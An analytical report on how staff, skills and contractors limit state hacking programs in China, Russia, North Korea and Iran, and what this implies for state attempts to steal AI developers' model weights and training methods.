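# Capacity limits and opportunity costs in state hacking programs, and what they mean for attacks on AI developers

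## What limits a state hacking program?

A state hacking program consists of the government units that break into foreign computer systems and the companies and freelancers that do so for them. Much of the work is espionage, but some is theft to raise money, and some prepares or carries out sabotage. In China, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the main civilian intelligence service, conducts most of the foreign espionage, according to *China's Cyber Capabilities*, a 2022 report to the US Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, is also a customer for stolen information. In 2025, US prosecutors described a contractor that had tried to sell such information to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, as the news site The Record reported. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has its own Cyberspace Force. Russia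 splits the work among its military intelligence agency (the GRU), domestic security service (the FSB) and foreign intelligence service (the SVR). North Korea's hackers answer mainly to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, and Iran's to the Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry.

All of these services have to choose their targets. A serious intrusion can take many months and people in half a dozen different jobs, who are not working on other targets in the meantime.

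### One operation, from order to use

A 2021 US criminal case gives an unusually full view of those jobs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021) alleges that the MSS branch in Hainan province set up a front company, Hainan Xiandun, in 2011 and used it to employ hackers and linguists until at least 2018. The department's announcement of the case, *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, also describes these claims as allegations.

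One of the group's many targets was a Cambodian government ministry. China and Cambodia were in talks over the use of the Mekong River, and China evidently wanted to know what Cambodia was thinking. The indictment contains no written order, but the dates suggest that the hacking was connected to the talks. The group began preparing to hack the Cambodian government in February 2017. Eleven months later, on January 10, 2018, China discussed the river with Cambodia and several other countries, and the hackers took the ministry's data on those discussions the same day.

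Three MSS officers supervised the hackers and linguists and handled training, payroll, paid vacations and performance awards. Wu Shurong, who joined in 2013, worked under them. According to prosecutors, he did three jobs at once, writing malicious software, breaking into systems and supervising other hackers. The branch's officers also received software from the ministry in May 2012 to use against foreign victims, so not all of its tools were built locally.

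The group also needed people who could understand the files it stole. In January 2018 it recruited Cambodian linguists to translate stolen files, which suggests that it had the documents before it had enough people to read them. In 2014, an officer had overseen the hiring of English linguists from a local university's language school. Professors at the university also helped to recruit hackers, partly through prize competitions, and one helped to run the company's payroll.

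It is not publicly known who ultimately used the Mekong files. The end users are clearer for some of the group's other thefts. One of the officers kept in touch for years with institutes that design submarines for a state-owned shipbuilder. The group also took data from a Malaysian rail company while a Chinese state firm was seeking a multibillion-dollar contract from that company.

The Hainan charges include little detail about the analyst's job of deciding what is worth stealing and explaining what it means. A second case shows more of that work. Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with hackers who broke into US defense contractors. The hackers sent him lists of the files they could reach and he told them which to take, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He translated some of the material, and he and the hackers wrote reports on its value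 for the final beneficiaries. Without someone who knew aircraft, the hackers would have had to guess from file names which files to take.

The security company Mandiant had already inferred much the same division of labor for a far larger operation. Its report *APT1* (2013) traced thefts from at least 141 organizations to a group that it identified as a PLA unit in Shanghai. Mandiant reasoned that the group's operators must depend on linguists, researchers, malware developers, industry experts who turn a customer's request into instructions, and people who deliver the results, as well as staff who handle computers, money, buildings and shipping. The group took 6.5 terabytes from one victim in ten months, which is more than an operator could read, so sorting it must have been a separate job.

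Even vetting staff takes effort. Uren (2022), in *Srsly Risky Biz*, discussed a Financial Times investigation of the Hainan company, which tested would-be translators on sensitive documents from US government agencies without telling them what the job was. Uren suggests that this approach, which looks reckless to a Western intelligence service, may suit a program that steals at scale, because careful vetting would slow it down.

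### Capacity, opportunity cost and tasking

A program's capacity is the amount of hacking work of a given quality that a state can carry out in a year. Quality matters because fifty people who can get into a poorly defended ministry might never get into a well-defended bank, and adding fifty more with the same skills may not help.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best other operation that the same people and tools could have carried out. According to the Hainan group's diary, on the day of the Mekong theft its members were also moving stolen research on underwater acoustics and preparing intrusions at an American manufacturer of aircraft and marine craft and at a university in Hawaii. If the Mekong theft took hours that could have gone to any one of these, its opportunity cost is what the most valuable of them would have gained from those hours. Opportunity cost does not include wages,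 and it is zero if the staff would otherwise have been idle.

In a study of how AI companies can protect their models, RAND (2024) warned against estimating the cost of a state's attack as if the state were starting from nothing. A service that already maintains infrastructure and a stock of software flaws can use them many times, so each further attack costs much less than the first. But each use also risks exposure. When security companies publicized the Hainan group's methods, its members noticed and tried to change them. Mandiant published more than 3,000 technical traces of the Shanghai unit's work in the hope of raising that unit's costs, at least for a while.

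Tasking covers the orders and standing priorities that determine whom a hacking unit targets and why. Sometimes a minister's order may pass down a chain of command, but Su Bin's case is less clear. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, US officials identified his partners as PLA hackers, but it remained unknown whether anyone in government had ordered the work. In their emails, the hackers sounded like freelancers advertising their past jobs. The contractor that tried to sell stolen data to 43 bureaus was also guessing at what officials would buy. Where tasking works this way, hackers can shift their effort to a new target simply because they believe someone will pay, without any leader deciding that they should.

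### Staff, experts and approvals

A state's "limited capacity" can mean at least three things, and an argument that holds for one often fails for another.

Total staff is the least restrictive limit. A headcount includes translators, IT workers and payroll clerks as well as operators, and a service can hire many of these people quickly. The Hainan branch, for example, recruited from the nearest university.

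Highly skilled staff are harder to find. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put China's shortage of skilled cybersecurity professionals at about 1.4 million, and quoted a Chinese official who said in 2018 that the country produced only about 8,000 cybersecurity graduates a year. The shortage covers the whole economy, including defenders, so it shows how hard the MSS must compete for talent but not how many hackers it lacks. *Russian Cyber Units* (Bowen, 2021), written for the US Congress, reports the same trouble in Russia's services, which compete with private employers and rival agencies for the same people and so often hire outside hackers or buy tools.

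Money does less to strengthen a state hacking program than one might expect. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) observed that more than 40 states had publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, with little appreciation of the time and resources an effective one requires. He lists five ingredients: people, exploits (ways of using software flaws), tools, infrastructure and organization. A shortage of one can hold a state back even if it has plenty of another. Skill is also partly specific to the target. According to a review of Smeets's book from American University, precisely targeted operations need custom tools and detailed knowledge of the victim's systems. An operator who has spent a year inside a railway company's network can apply only some of what they learned there to an AI developer's network.

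A service may run fewer operations than its experts could handle, because its leaders will approve and supervise only so many. The SVR may be an example. In 2018 a Dutch newspaper reported that Dutch intelligence had penetrated the SVR's own infrastructure, and private security firms then saw less activity from the service for some years. Bowen gives no sign that it had lost staff. Caution seems the more likely explanation, although the SVR specializes in staying hidden and may have become better at avoiding detection.

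Supervision can be poor as well as scarce. The US government attributed the hacking of political campaigns in 2016 to both the GRU and the SVR, and Bowen notes that Russian units often run similar operations with no apparent awareness of each other. This duplication wastes staff time in a way that headcount figures don't show.

The need for senior approval seems to be a weak limit on routine theft. In September 2015 China's president promised the United States that his government would not steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Prosecutors allege that about a month later the Hainan group broke into a New Jersey aircraft servicing company and went on to take proprietary data. Either senior leaders approved of this despite the promise, or nobody thought it necessary to ask them. But they would almost certainly notice an operation that tied up a thousand people.

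These distinctions matter for any forecast. A leader can lift a limit on approvals in an afternoon, whereas training an expert takes years.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

Counting operations requires a unit of size. The most widely used scale in debates about AI security comes from a 2024 study by RAND, a US research organization, on the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. RAND sorted attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect AI companies' research methods, reprints the definitions. The levels grade single operations, so the same service can run an OC2 attack one week and have an OC4 operation under way all year.

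| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
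| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The upper two levels concern states. A standard state operation (OC4) is comparable to, or somewhat less capable than, the work of 100 people for a year with up to $10 million to spend on that operation. The group has experience in fields such as cybersecurity, the recruitment of human sources and physical operations. It starts with vast infrastructure and can draw on state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. RAND says the top cyber-capable nations can execute such operations "more than 100 times per year".

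A top-priority state operation (OC5) is comparable to, or somewhat less capable than, 1,000 people working for several years with up to $1 billion. They come from many professions, and their experience and expertise are years ahead of anything public. They also have the state's legal cover, its interception capabilities, and the infrastructure and access it has developed over decades. The level includes only "the handful of operations most prioritized by the world's most capable nation-states".

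From OC4 to OC5, the headcount grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold, while the number of operations a year falls from more than a hundred to a handful. If stealing a model's weights takes an OC4 operation, the state has to give it one of a hundred or more places that year, but if it takes OC5, the state has to displace another operation that its head of government cares about.

The scale is a good common vocabulary, but its figures are informed opinion, not measurements of what any particular country can do. RAND's analysts drew up the levels in consultation with experts and describe them as thresholds along a continuum. They interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies for the whole study, and the interviewees disagreed more about the feasibility of particular attacks at OC4 and OC5 than at the lower levels. Many of the national security experts also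 said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so outsiders can't check "more than 100" against a list. The 2026 report repeats the first estimate and doesn't supply a second.

### Where AI developers come in

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen training method can be worth even more, because it can improve each later model if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. As AI models become more valuable, the companies that build them become better targets, and a hacking program with limited capacity could respond in several ways. It could attack them no more than before, because its existing tasks still rank higher or its leaders dislike the risk. It could move people and tools from other targets, which is reallocation. Or it could add capacity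 through hiring, contractors or automation and leave its other work alone, which is expansion.

If the Hainan branch had been ordered to steal from an AI company in January 2018, it would have had to say it was too busy, drop a target such as the Mekong files, or return to the university for more recruits. Similarly, when AI models become more valuable, a program with limited capacity could attack their developers no more than before, divert effort from other targets, or grow.

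## How many people hack for China, Russia, North Korea and Iran?

Moving a hundred hackers to a new target would disrupt other work more in a program of 2,000 than in one of 100,000. None of the four governments publishes the size of its hacking workforce, so estimates come from rival governments, defectors and researchers who read job advertisements and court papers. The estimates range from a few thousand people for North Korea to more than 175,000 for China, and there is no credible total for Russia. Several also count support staff, propagandists or soldiers who jam satellites.

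### China: how a ratio became 175,000

On April 27, 2023, Christopher Wray, then FBI director, asked a US House committee for more money to fight hacking. He said that even if all the FBI's cyber agents and intelligence analysts worked only on China, "Chinese hackers would still outnumber FBI Cyber personnel by at least 50 to 1" (Warminsky, *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'*). He did not give the number of Chinese hackers or of FBI cyber personnel.

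RAND's 2024 study states that Wray "implied" a Chinese workforce of more than 175,000 hackers, and cites only this testimony. The number fits if the FBI had about 3,500 cyber staff, since 50 times 3,500 is 175,000, but RAND doesn't give the FBI figure it used.

The 3,500 figure looks high compared with other FBI numbers. The head of the FBI's cyber division told Congress in 2022 that the bureau had more than 800 cyber-trained agents in its field offices, The Cipher Brief (2023) reported. The whole FBI requested funding for only 3,215 intelligence analysts (Wray, 2023, *Federal Bureau of Investigation Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2024*). To reach 3,500 with agents and analysts alone, about 2,700 of those analysts, or 84 percent, would have had to work on hacking. The FBI also needs analysts for terrorism, foreign spies and organized crime, so the 3,500 probably includes technical and administrative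 staff.

The estimate for China drops sharply if the FBI figure is smaller. Fifty times the 800 agents alone is 40,000. If one in five of the bureau's analysts also worked on hacking, the total would be about 72,000. Wray's wording allows any of these totals because he first mentioned agents and analysts, then referred to "FBI Cyber personnel", which could mean everyone who works on the subject. Semafor blurred the categories further by reporting that the money would help employ 200 more cyber agents. The FBI had asked for 192 positions, of which only 31 were for agents and 153 were for professional staff other than analysts.

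Wray was defending a request for $63.4 million, which gave him a reason to count the other side broadly and his own side narrowly. He could still be right, and the FBI presumably has secret intelligence on the matter. But he never said who counts as a Chinese hacker. His total might include soldiers, intelligence officers, employees of private contractors, criminals who sometimes work for the state, and support staff.

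Estimates for the Chinese military offer a partial check on the supposed total of 175,000 hackers. Until 2024 the PLA grouped its space, cyber and information warfare units in a Strategic Support Force. *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites US estimates that this force probably had 200,000 to 250,000 members. If all 175,000 hackers had served there, they would have made up 70 to 88 percent of the force and left few people to run China's military satellites. So either a large share of them work outside the military or the number is too high.

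The Cyberspace Force, one of three successors to the Strategic Support Force that the PLA dissolved in April 2024, has no published headcount. Costello (2025), in *The Cyberspace Force*, reconstructed its structure from thousands of recruitment notices, procurement documents and similar sources. He found five regional bases that collect technical intelligence. Four have about 35 offices in total, and the fifth has at least six units in the Beijing area. He also lists seven cyber units under a separate national base that runs cyber offense.

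That national base also handles electronic warfare, psychological warfare and research. Its electronic warfare arm has sites in places such as Tibet and Hainan, with antennas 30 meters wide for tracking and jamming satellites. The people who run those antennas belong to the Cyberspace Force, but they don't break into computers. Costello writes that specific numbers are hard to find, but he calls the growth of China's technical intelligence and cyber forces over the past decade remarkable.

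Costello's account also gives a reason not to equate staff numbers with capacity. Before the PLA's reforms, its branches looked for software flaws, built tools and bought infrastructure separately. Now they can share these. He argues that sharing makes each operation cheaper and more effective, so the PLA could have gained capacity over these years even if it had hired nobody.

The biggest gap in the Chinese figures is the MSS, which publishes no staff numbers. Even a leaked payroll would leave out many of its hackers, such as those at the Hainan front company.

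Chinese universities produced about 8,000 cybersecurity graduates in 2018. At that rate, filling 175,000 hacking jobs would take almost 22 years, even if every graduate took one. Many hackers have degrees in other subjects, and Chinese universities may produce more cybersecurity graduates now. Still, it is hard to believe that China has 175,000 highly skilled hackers. A total in the tens of thousands is credible if Wray's ratio is roughly right and his definition was broad. We don't know how many of those hackers could break into a well-defended company.

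### North Korea: a decade of South Korean counts

South Korean officials and researchers have been estimating the number of North Korea's hackers for more than a decade. In 2013 Kim Kwan-jin, then the defense minister, said that the North had a cyberwarfare staff of 3,000. In 2014 a military source told the Yonhap news agency that the number was 5,900, according to SecurityWeek's *North Korea Doubles Cyber War Personnel*. In January 2015 South Korea's Defense Ministry published a figure of 6,000 but didn't explain how it was calculated, according to the Associated Press's *South Korea: North Korea has 6,000-member cyber army* (2015).

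The Korea Institute for National Unification, a research institute in Seoul, raised the estimate to 7,700 in 2017, but the Defense Ministry still used 6,800 in its 2020 white paper. South Korea's Cyber Operations Command gave the latest figure in October 2024, when it told parliament that the North had about 8,400 hackers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea*.

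These numbers came from several different offices, which may not have counted the same people, so they may not show how much the force actually grew. The drop from 7,700 to 6,800 almost certainly reflects a difference in counting, since nobody reported that North Korea had cut 900 hackers from its force. The near doubling before 2014 also looks suspicious. The military source dated the figure of 3,000 to two years earlier, and two years is a short time to train 2,900 more skilled people. Better intelligence or a wider definition probably accounts for some of the increase.

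Breakdowns of two of the counts suggest that only about a fifth of the people counted were hackers in a strict sense. The military source in 2014 said that the hacking unit of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, had some 1,200 professional hackers, which is 20 percent of the 5,900 total. The 2017 count included 1,700 well-trained people in seven hacking organizations and about 6,000 people in some ten support organizations (Kim, 2017, *Number of N. Korean hackers rises to 7,700*). The people in the hacking organizations made up 22 percent of that total.

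If the same proportion applied to the 8,400 people of 2024, North Korea would have 1,700 to 1,900 hackers in the strict sense. But the proportion is uncertain. Kim's article also calls the 6,000 support workers "professional hackers", which is either a loose translation or a sign that many of them do more than support. The 2014 source described only one bureau's unit, so there may have been hackers elsewhere too.

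A US Army estimate from 2020 is much higher. The Army estimated that Andariel, which maps enemy networks, had about 1,600 members and Bluenoroff, which steals money, had about 1,700, according to Packet Storm's *US Army report says many North Korean hackers operate from abroad*. Together they have about 3,300 people, or 39 percent of 8,400, and the Army had no number for Lazarus, the third group it described. So a reasonable range for North Korea is roughly 1,700 to 3,300 hackers, though the upper figure could be too low.

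South Korea's military believes that North Korea is still adding hacking capacity and improving its hackers' skills, but it didn't give a new estimate of how many hackers the North has. In July 2026 a South Korean lawmaker disclosed that the military had faced 18,951 cyberattacks in 2025, 108 percent more than in 2022, according to 詹 (2026), *3年暴增108%！ 韓國軍方遭網攻次數創5年新高 「這國」正強化駭客能力…*, on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

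The attack figures are a poor substitute for a headcount. Attempts can multiply without new staff, since one person can send the same message to ten targets or a thousand. The Cyber Operations Command also reported that none of the roughly 15,000 attempts in the first nine months of 2024 had led to a major breach, so most can't have taken much skilled labor.

The number of North Korean hackers also depends on whether the country's IT workers are included. Thousands of them hold remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, according to Sekoia's *Beyond Lazarus*, a September 2026 study by two security companies. Their main task is to send their salaries home, but some use their access to an employer's systems to help with further operations. Including them could add thousands to the total. Sekoia also found that the regime constantly reorganizes its hacking units, partly to keep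 them competing for Kim Jong-un's favor, which makes counts from different years hard to compare.

Spending figures are even less reliable. RAND cites a defector's allegation, made in a 2015 BBC interview, that North Korea spent 10 to 20 percent of its military budget, or $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. That is $67,000 to $133,000 for each of the 6,000 people in that year's official count. North Korea pays its people very little, so the money would have had to cover a great deal of equipment, training and foreign travel. The defector may have overestimated the spending.

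### Russia: officers on wanted posters

There is no equivalent of the South Korean series for Russia. A major reason, according to a 2022 study by CEPA, a Washington think tank, is that Russia has no single cyber command whose staff outsiders could try to count. Its defense minister announced one in 2013, due by the end of 2014, but the military never set it up. In 2017 the deputy chair of the Russian parliament's defense committee denied that the country had a cyber command or cyber troops.

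Russia's state hackers work for two FSB centers, the SVR, and two directorates of the military's General Staff, one of which is the GRU. CEPA found that these agencies overlap heavily, recruit from the same universities, and sometimes hire each other's people. It describes a Moscow student who faced conscription and chose the cyber troops over a distant barracks, then accepted a job offer from the FSB when his service ended. Anyone who added up estimates for the army and the FSB from different years could easily count him twice.

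Hackers at research institutes are also hard to count. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned an institute that had worked on gunpowder and explosives since before the Russian Revolution. The Treasury held it responsible for a tool that hackers used against a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017. Some of the institute's employees clearly contributed to a state hacking operation, while many others presumably still work on explosives, and the sanctions notice provides no way to separate the two groups.

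Indictments give exact numbers, but only for the people whom prosecutors can name. In July 2018, the United States charged 12 GRU officers over the hacking of Democratic Party organizations and the Clinton campaign (Aitel, d'Antoine and colleagues, *Russia's Cyber Operations*, 2022). Two GRU units, 26165 and 74455, carried out the intrusions. Unit 26165 had specialized departments, including one that wrote malware and another that ran campaigns against large numbers of people. This division of labor resembles the one in the Hainan case, although the Russian officers were uniformed staff.

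In 2021 US authorities accused three officers of the FSB's 16th Center of a campaign from 2012 to 2017 that targeted more than 3,300 people at more than 500 companies, many of them in the energy industry. Three officers may be enough to direct a campaign on that scale, but others probably built tools, maintained servers and read the stolen data. The indictments therefore give only a minimum headcount. They show that the GRU and the FSB each have teams of skilled officers, but not whether there are ten such teams or two hundred.

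There isn't even a minimum estimate of the number of SVR hackers. CEPA notes that investigators have never publicly tied an attack to a particular SVR unit, though they have done so for units of the GRU and the FSB. A count based on exposed officers would therefore be least accurate for some of Russia's most careful hackers.

The evidence is better on where Russia's hackers come from. The number of universities teaching information security grew from 73 to 170 by 2014, and the military's new technology park on the Black Sea houses eight "research companies", units in which conscripts with technical degrees do their service. But Aitel and colleagues describe the emigration of skilled people as a persistent problem that will probably shrink the talent pool, at least in the near term. The services also purged one of the FSB's two hacking centers after the 2016 election hacking was exposed. Two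 senior officers faced treason charges and the center's head had to leave. Such losses can set back a program's best work for years, even though they barely change its headcount.

### Iran: thousands of recruits and a thousand battalions

Most of the public numbers on Iran are about ten years old. *The Iranian Cyber Threat*, Freilich's study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, collects them from earlier reports. By 2015 the Revolutionary Guards had reportedly recruited thousands of people for cyber work and had become the country's dominant hacking organization. By 2016 Iran was reportedly spending over $1 billion a year on its cyber capabilities, about half as much as Britain. According to Iranian data, the cyber budget grew twelvefold between 2013 and 2021.

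Very little of this budget data can be used to estimate the number of hackers. Freilich's list of Iran's cyber institutions includes bodies that protect power plants and other infrastructure, police who monitor internet use, and a national emergency response team. The government has also spent years building a separate domestic internet that it can keep running when it cuts the country off from the global one. A "cyber budget" could cover any of these. And if the Iranian data are in rials, inflation alone would explain much of the twelvefold rise.

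The Basij, a paramilitary force under the Revolutionary Guards that is responsible for domestic order, claims to have 1,000 cyber battalions. Even at 100 people each, that would be 100,000, more than the lower estimates for China. Nothing in Iran's hacking record suggests a hacking force that large. If there are anywhere near that many battalions, most of their members probably post propaganda and report dissidents.

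The Basij also gives work to about 50 outside groups, and the Revolutionary Guards sometimes hire several contractors for a single operation. Membership of the groups changes all the time, so adding up their members would count some people more than once. Counting only government employees would miss much of the workforce.

Experts who have seen broadly the same evidence disagree about how good Iran's hackers are. Some consider Iran a third-tier power that has lost much of its talent to emigration and mostly attacks poorly defended targets because it can't get into better-defended ones. Others place it at the top of the second tier. They cite its investment in universities, where about 18 percent of students were reportedly studying computer science in the late 2010s, and its use of compulsory military service to steer technical graduates into the security services. A more accurate headcount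 would do little to settle the disagreement, which is mostly about quality.

### The estimates together

| Country | Estimate | Who made it, and when | What it includes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | More than 175,000 | RAND, 2024, from Wray's 2023 testimony | "Chinese hackers", with no definition | Depends on an unstated FBI figure; the 800 agents alone would give 40,000 |
| China | 200,000 to 250,000 | US estimates cited by CSIS | The whole former Strategic Support Force | Includes space and information warfare; excludes the MSS |
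| North Korea | 3,000 | South Korean defense minister, 2013 | Cyberwarfare staff | No method given |
| North Korea | 5,900, with 1,200 professional hackers | Military source, 2014, in SecurityWeek | Cyberwarfare personnel | Anonymous; the breakdown covers one bureau |
| North Korea | 6,000 | South Korean Defense Ministry, January 2015 | "Cyber army" | No method given |
| North Korea | 7,700, with 1,700 in hacking units | Korea Institute for National Unification, 2017 | Hacking and support organizations | Unclear what the support workers do |
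| North Korea | 6,800 | South Korean Defense Ministry, 2020 | Cyber troops | Lower than the 2017 figure, so probably a different definition |
| North Korea | 3,300 in two groups | US Army, 2020, in Packet Storm | Andariel and Bluenoroff | No number for Lazarus |
| North Korea | 8,400 | South Korean Cyber Operations Command, 2024 | "Hackers" | No breakdown |
| North Korea | $400 million to $800 million | Allegation from 2015, cited by RAND | Cyber operations | Traces back to a defector |
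| Russia | No total; 12 GRU and 3 FSB officers charged in two cases | US prosecutors, 2018 and 2021 | Named suspects | A minimum only; nothing for the SVR |
| Iran | "Thousands" | Reports from about 2015, in Freilich | Revolutionary Guards cyber recruits | Old and vague |
| Iran | 1,000 battalions | The Basij, in Freilich | Paramilitary cyber units | A boast, and probably mostly propaganda work |
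| Iran | Over $1 billion a year by 2016; twelvefold growth from 2013 to 2021 | Press reports and Iranian data, in Freilich | All cyber spending | Mixes hacking with defense and perhaps censorship |

### American and British forces

The United States and Britain publish figures for some of their own units. US Cyber Command planned its Cyber Mission Force, the military's main body of hackers and network defenders, as 133 teams with about 6,200 people. About half of the teams protect the military's networks. Britain has planned to expand its National Cyber Force, which conducts offensive operations, to about 3,000 people by 2030. These figures exclude most staff at the National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, which do much of the two countries' electronic spying.

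North Korea's total of 8,400 hackers is barely comparable to the US Cyber Mission Force's smaller total, because the North Korean figure probably includes thousands of support workers and the American one leaves out the country's largest spy agency. A better comparison would be between North Korea's 1,700 to 3,300 hackers in the stricter sense and the American teams that conduct attacks, though even those definitions differ.

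The countries rank differently by spending. According to RAND, the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion for training. The operations budget alone is about five to nine times North Korea's alleged cyber budget. Labor is far cheaper in North Korea than in the United States, so the gap in staff is smaller than the gap in money. But the US training budget is more than three times the highest estimate of North Korea's total cyber budget, which probably affects the skill of US staff more than their number.

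The Chinese figures are the hardest to compare with Western ones. Wray's ratio compares China's hackers with the FBI's 800 cyber agents, who investigate crimes. Few of those agents would count as hackers in any country's statistics, so the ratio doesn't show that China has 50 times as many hackers as the United States. It does give some idea of how many intrusions each investigator has to deal with.

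### Which differences between countries survive

China's program is very probably much larger than North Korea's. Even the lowest estimate based on Wray's ratio, 40,000 people, is almost five times North Korea's 8,400, and both numbers use a broad definition. The two programs would be equal in size only if the ratio were about 10 to 1 instead of 50 to 1. The Cyberspace Force's large network of regional bases also makes a small Chinese program hard to imagine.

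China's program is probably also larger than Russia's or Iran's, but the evidence for this is more official judgment than counting. Wray told the same hearing that China had "a bigger hacking program than every other major nation", according to WEIS Radio's *Chinese cyber threat 'unparalleled,' FBI director says*. He had access to classified estimates, but he also had a budget to defend. Nothing in the public record for Russia or Iran contradicts him, although there is so little public information about Russia that a contradiction would be hard to spot.

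The order of the other three is unknown. North Korea and Iran both seem to have thousands of people in the broad sense, but the Iranian figure is too vague to rank above or below the North Korean one. Russia could plausibly have fewer people than either, or several times as many.

North Korea's hacking workforce has probably grown since 2013, because several South Korean institutions using different methods have raised their estimates over the long run. The rate of growth is less certain. An increase from 3,000 to 8,400 would mean that the workforce almost tripled in eleven years, but if the first count missed people, the true increase could be half that or less.

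For an attack on an AI developer, the difference between China and North Korea matters most. A standard state operation (OC4) involves about 100 people. That would be 3 to 6 percent of North Korea's hackers in the strict sense, and about a quarter of one percent of the lowest estimate for China. The Chinese total, however, includes many people who could not do the job.

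## How much capacity do contractors and criminals add?

A government that wants more hacking than its own staff can do can hire companies, pay or pressure criminals, or call on volunteers. If these outsiders add capacity quickly, a state that spends more soon gets many more operations (economists would call this supply elastic), and the headcount of its own services matters less. But outsiders may be useful mainly for ordinary jobs, such as copying a dissident's email, and unable to break into a well-defended company. In that case, extra money would add little to a state's capacity for its hardest operations.

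The best evidence comes from China, where someone leaked a contractor's internal files in 2024.

### i-Soon's staff

On February 16, 2024, an anonymous user posted more than 570 files, images and chat messages from the contractor i-Soon on the code-sharing site GitHub. US prosecutors later accused i-Soon of working with at least 43 bureaus of China's two security ministries. Researchers generally accept that the files are genuine. HarfangLab, in *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering*, found no sign of tampering, but cautioned that the leaker may have held some files back and that many of the leaked files are sales material.

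HarfangLab estimates that i-Soon had about 70 people, while *Same Same, but Different* (Bernsen, 2024) counts about 130 names on the leaked staff lists. The founders spoke of roughly a hundred employees. According to *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), by the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service, i-Soon claimed in a sales presentation to have more than 70 people in its hacking teams alone. The staff lists may include people who had left, and i-Soon had good reason to inflate its teams in the presentation, so a hundred is a fair middle figure.

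Few of these people could do difficult work. In March 2022 an i-Soon engineer wrote to a colleague that only four or five people in his department were capable of breaking into systems. Kang and Soo (2024) reported in *Chinese hacking industry linked to the state through connections, alcohol, and sex* that most of the staff had vocational qualifications and no university degree. HarfangLab concluded that i-Soon couldn't research software flaws itself and had trouble even obtaining malicious software, some of which it seems to have bought from partners. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because i-Soon was a registered supplier to a state database of software flaws, and the BfV notes that this status obliged it to submit at least five minor flaws a year.

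Wages at i-Soon were low and stagnant. Mizzima (2024) reported that one employee complained the boss had bought a car worth over a million yuan ($139,000) instead of giving the team a raise. The company probably couldn't have paid much more. Its chief executive put 2021 revenue at 70 million yuan ($9.7 million). That is $75,000 to $97,000 per employee, which had to cover salaries, offices, software and a lot of entertaining.

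The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, which became public in March 2025, puts i-Soon's 2021 revenue in the tens of millions of dollars and says its executives expected about $75 million by 2025. The chief executive gave a much lower figure in private. Prosecutors may have had better records, or someone may have confused yuan with dollars. The lower figure fits better with the complaints about pay.

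### Customers and prices

Most of i-Soon's known customers were police. Before the leak, its website listed the Ministry of Public Security, 11 provincial-level security bureaus and about 40 municipal police departments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The contract lists also include the MSS, the military and private companies.

Local police in China hire hackers to pursue local interests. The security bureau of Bayingol, a prefecture in Xinjiang, hired i-Soon to hack the email of Uyghur emigrants and their families at home, according to Defense One's *China is turning to private firms for offensive cyber operations*. i-Soon thought Vietnamese traffic data would sell in Yunnan, which borders Vietnam, and data on exiled Tibetans would sell in Tibet. Few of these jobs needed the country's best hackers, and a prefecture's police could hardly have afforded them.

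The prices were correspondingly modest. A New York Times article in the Star Tribune reported several, and the indictment and other accounts of the leak give others.

| What i-Soon sold | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Individual software tools and licenses | 30,000 to 800,000 yuan (about $4,000 to $110,000) | BfV |
| Access to a website of Vietnam's traffic police | Under $15,000 | Star Tribune |
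| One hacked email inbox | $10,000 to $75,000 | U.S. Department of Justice |
| "Data acquisition service" for another Chinese technology company | $22,800 | Defense One |
| A contract with police in Hebei province | $40,000 | Kang and Soo |
| Software to help run disinformation campaigns and hack accounts on X | $100,000 | Star Tribune |
| Monitoring of one email address | $125,000 for a year, $300,000 for three | Defense One |
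| Personal information behind social media accounts | $278,000 | Star Tribune |

The price of an inbox gives a rough idea of the labor involved. i-Soon's revenue was $75,000 to $97,000 per employee a year, so a $10,000 inbox brought in as much as an average employee did in five to seven weeks, and a $75,000 inbox as much as one did in nine months to a year. The work must usually have taken less time than that, or i-Soon would have lost money on it. One intrusion can also yield many inboxes. Prosecutors allege that in 2022 and 2023 i-Soon got into the email server of a large American religious organization and gained access to about 200 addresses.

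The prices probably overstate what hacking costs in China. Kang and Soo found that i-Soon executives colluded with competitors to rig bids and paid thousands of dollars in "introduction fees" to the man who brought them the Hebei contract. A buyer who cut out the middlemen might have paid less for the same work. The BfV, however, describes intense competition that gives agencies cheap, tailor-made tools.

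### Stealing first and selling later

i-Soon often broke into a system before anyone had asked it to. HarfangLab found that it would copy a few documents as samples, show them to possible customers and offer the rest. Some chats suggest that it kept quiet access to networks in the hope that a buyer would turn up. In 2022 the company planned to develop access in Afghanistan, Syria, Uzbekistan and Iran.

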